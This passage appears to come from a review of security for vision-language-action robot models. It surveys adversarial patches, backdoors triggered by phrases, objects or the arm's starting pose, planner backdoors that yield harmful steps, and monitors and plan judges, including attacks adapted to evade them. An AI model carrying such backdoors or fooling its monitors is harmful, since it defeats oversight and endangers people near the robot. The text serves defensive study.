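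The simplest way to attack these robots is through the camera. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) tested seven kinds of adversarial patches, which are patterns designed to mislead a neural network. They optimised each patch on one of four groups of simulated tasks. With a patch in view, the public model OpenVLA completed at most 10% of the tasks in any group. The attacker needs a public model related to the robot's own, but not the robot's private training data.

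A failed task may do no harm, and some attacks only make the robot stop. *ActFovea* (2026) cites one attack that uses altered images to keep a robot inactive and another that adds small, smooth deviations within a chunk of actions. Comparing an arm's motion with its motor commands would not reveal the first attack, because the arm stays still as commanded.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only in response to a trigger. To plant one, an attacker has to tamper with the training data or the model itself. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the model works normally without the trigger. *AttackVLA* (2025) used an object and a phrase together as the trigger for a sequence of actions chosen by the attacker, both in simulation and on real robots.

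*State Backdoor* (2026) uses the arm's starting pose as the backdoor's trigger instead of a visual cue. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across five vision-language-action models and five real tasks, without affecting normal performance. Inspecting the images would not reveal the trigger, and neither would checking for false joint readings, because the readings that activate the backdoor are accurate.

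Some robots use a language model to divide a task into steps before another program carries them out. *MuTRAP* (Zhang and Rakin, 2025) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in such a model so that trigger words make it plan harmful steps, such as having a kitchen robot cut someone's hand. The attacker usually can't change the main language model because it sits on a central server, so the attack hides the backdoor in a small set of parameters added for a particular task. An operator who installs these parameters from an untrusted supplier could also install the backdoor.

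*StepTrigger* (2026) studies backdoors in the planners of legged robots and warns that a compromised planner can select unsafe waypoints. The robot would then walk to the wrong place with a normal gait.

### Checking the plan before the robot acts

Two of the same Binghamton researchers helped develop *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a defence that uses a separate language model to judge whether each plan is safe. A plan may be dangerous only because of how several steps combine. In one example, a robot pours bleach into a cup, carries the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with harmless steps in between.

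PROTEA first trims the description of the room to the objects that the plan uses. A language model then checks one action at a time, taking into account the actions before it. After each approved action, a second call to the model updates the description, for example to record that a cup now contains bleach. If the model labels an action malicious, the robot stops.

Altaweel and colleagues wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into 750 harmless household plans. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a simpler method that shows the judge the whole plan and the whole room at once. Recall is the share of harmful plans the judge flagged, and precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

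| Judge | Recall, whole plan | Precision, whole plan | Recall, step by step | Precision, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

For these three models, checking each step caused many more false alarms and caught few additional attacks. The judges flagged harmless actions such as walking towards a bin. If half the plans in the dataset were harmful, the precision figures would mean that the judges rejected 3–10% of harmless plans when they saw the whole plan and 22–43% when they checked each step. People would soon switch off a household robot that refused a quarter of its normal jobs.

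The step-by-step method did help three other models, LLaMA3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Phi-4, which caught only 51–79% of harmful plans when given everything at once. All six judges date from 2024 or 2025, and current models would probably do better.

The tests included well-hidden harmful steps, but apparently not an attacker who repeatedly adjusted a plan until the judge approved it. The method also assumes that the judge is trustworthy and that the robot's description of the room is correct. If an altered image makes the robot record detergent as water, the judge will have no basis for rejecting the plan. Even if the plan is safe, a VLA with a backdoor could still drop the knife during an approved step.

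### Monitors designed for ordinary failures

Researchers have built many monitors that watch the policy itself, mostly to catch accidents such as a missed grasp. Accidents are common; according to *SAFE* (2025), VLAs complete 80–90% of familiar tasks but only 30–60% of unfamiliar ones.

One approach compares successive action chunks. Suppose a policy plans 16 steps, the robot carries out eight, and the policy plans again. The first eight steps of the new chunk cover the same period as the last eight of the old one. If the old chunk goes left around a bottle and the new one goes right, the policy may be failing, or it may just have sampled the other route. A method called STAC therefore samples many chunks each time and compares the two distributions over the shared steps. In tests by Xu and colleagues, this took 1.45 seconds per planning step with 256 samples, which was too slow for their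 real robots.

Their own system, FAIL-Detect, measures how unfamiliar the robot's situation is. Its best version works as follows:

1. A neural network trains on successful runs only. It learns to convert the camera features and joint positions into numbers that look like standard random noise.
2. During a new run, familiar situations produce noise of the usual size, while unfamiliar ones tend to produce larger values. The sum of the squared values is the score.
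3. The threshold varies during the task, as in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, with a margin chosen to limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs.

This score takes about 0.04 seconds to compute. Xu and colleagues tested it and several alternatives on four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a rod, and on two real tasks, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. The best score in simulation had an average balanced accuracy of about 76%, and the best on the real robots had about 74%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing gives 50%. If false alarms really occurred in 5% of successful runs, 76% would mean the monitor caught 57% of failures.

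A varying threshold can also shorten the delay in detecting failures. In the nut task, a successful run took 151 time steps on average. STAC needed an average of 352 steps to detect a failure with its usual fixed threshold, and 119 with a varying one.

Changes in the scene caused many false alarms. Some scores flagged nearly every run, including successful ones, when the towel was crumpled at the start with a spatula beside it, or when the robot had to wipe with a green towel instead of a white or grey one. Thresholds calibrated in the new setting worked better, but calibrating them requires recording successful runs there first.

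Small calibration sets add another uncertainty. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) explains that a conformal guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of recordings, so a threshold computed from one set can have a higher error rate than the guarantee states. Xu and colleagues used 23 runs to set the margin for towel folding. If the margin equals the largest deviation in those runs, there is a 31% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% per run and a 9% chance that it exceeds 10%.

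*SAFE* instead reads the VLA's internal features, the numbers the network computes just before it outputs a movement. These features tend to fall in the same region when the robot is failing, even on different tasks. A small network trained on successful and failed runs learns to recognise that region. On new simulated tasks, a failed run scored higher than a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative and 54–62% for measures of the model's uncertainty about its output. The calculation adds less than a millisecond. The researchers also tested it on 13 tasks with a real arm, using 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each.

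Later monitors use different kinds of evidence. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines the policy's internal features with the consistency of successive action chunks and needs no examples of failure. *RAFAIL* (2026) tracks the relationships between the objects in a task, without access to the policy's internals. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses a vision-language model as a second filter to discard harmless anomalies.

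All these monitors were tested on ordinary failures, and an attack need not look like one. A robot with a backdoor, for example, may smoothly pick up a medicine box and drop it into the bin. Because attacks are so rare, almost all of a monitor's alarms would have some other cause.

### Monitors tested on attacks

*TMT* (2026) adapted several failure detectors, including the score from FAIL-Detect, to detect backdoors. These detectors had difficulty distinguishing a triggered backdoor from normal behaviour on an unfamiliar task. The paper's own detector checks whether the input data has its usual structure inside the VLA and changes as expected from one layer to the next. It learned from normal runs of three simulated tasks and was then tested on others. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) reads one internal layer to detect adversarial patches.

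*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) presents a monitor for VLAs that write out their reasoning before they act. The monitor checks whether the actions match the written plan.

| Monitor | Attack | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TMT* | Backdoor that makes the task fail | 100% | 0.57% of runs |
| *TMT* | Backdoor that gives the robot another goal | 83.4% | 8.57% of runs |
| *TMT* | Backdoor that opens the gripper | 73.6% | 0% of runs |
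| *Detect and Suppress* | Adversarial patches | 82–85% | 0.39–0.71%, probably per policy step |
| *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* | One object swapped for another | 100% | 10% |
| *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* | Attack adapted to the monitor | 6.7% | 10% |

The last two rows show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. Against an attack designed to evade it, the plan–action monitor did slightly worse than a random alarm. Another adapted attack made the robot look less suspicious than in normal operation about three-quarters of the time.

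The backdoors in the *TMT* tests came from earlier papers, so nobody had designed them to evade this detector. On a real arm, the detector caught every triggered run without a false alarm. But it has to find a triggered run on a familiar task before it can choose which layers to compare. For two of the backdoors, this comparison did more than the input check to detect attacks on unfamiliar tasks, so the first attack may be the hardest to catch.

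Wang, Xu and Li's defence comes closest to a physical residual. The joint readings, the arm's dimensions and the camera's position determine where the arm should appear in the image. The monitor compares this region with the places where the VLA's visual features resemble a robot. Patches disturb this match, and some create the features of a second, phantom robot. The mismatch is

D = √(w₁d₁² + w₂d₂² + …)

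where each d is the distance from a patch of the image to the expected region, and the weights w show how strongly each patch resembles the robot. The weights add up to 1. If 10% of the weight lies 100 pixels outside the region and the rest lies inside it, D is 32 pixels. If a phantom robot attracts half the weight, D rises to 71.

Wang and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to evade the monitor. One preserved the visual features of the real robot, and the other kept D small. Both did less damage than the original attacks, so designing an attack to evade the monitor made it less harmful. This is stronger evidence for the monitor than a high detection rate against attackers who know nothing about it.

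*ViSTR-GP* makes a similar comparison but assumes the camera is trustworthy and uses it to check the joint readings, while this defence does the reverse. An attacker who can falsify both the camera images and the joint readings could make them agree, as in Khazraei and colleagues' drone simulation. A backdoor activated by the arm's starting pose would probably also go undetected, because the VLA could locate the robot correctly and still choose the wrong action.

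### Limits that don't depend on the policy

Limits on speed, force and workspace apply to every command, however the policy produced it, as long as they run where the attacker can't change them. They can greatly reduce the harm from a collision. A 50 kg quadruped carries 225 J of kinetic energy at 3 m/s but only 25 J at 1 m/s.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* recommends a more flexible version, a safety filter like the one that keeps surgical instruments out of no-go zones. It works equally well against attacks and mistakes. On a walking robot, it could enforce balance, firm footholds and a minimum distance from people. Combining the filter with methods that keep a remotely operated robot stable despite network delays remains an open problem, because the filter and those methods may require different movements.

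But a robot can do serious harm within such limits, because some harmful actions need neither high speed nor much force. Altaweel and colleagues' dataset includes behaviours such as pouring detergent into a coffee maker and switching on a stove with paper on it. They also demonstrated a plan on a real robot that threw away a container of medicine.

Tighter limits prevent some of this harm but also make the robot less useful. A no-go zone around the stove prevents the fire, but it stops the robot from cooking. Pressing with 10 N is usually harmless with a flat gripper but can cause a deep cut with a knife. The robot could use a lower force limit whenever it holds something sharp, but it would need a reliable way to detect what it is holding. If that information comes from the camera, an altered image could raise the limit again. A switch in the knife rack, wired directly to the safety controller,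 would be harder to spoof.
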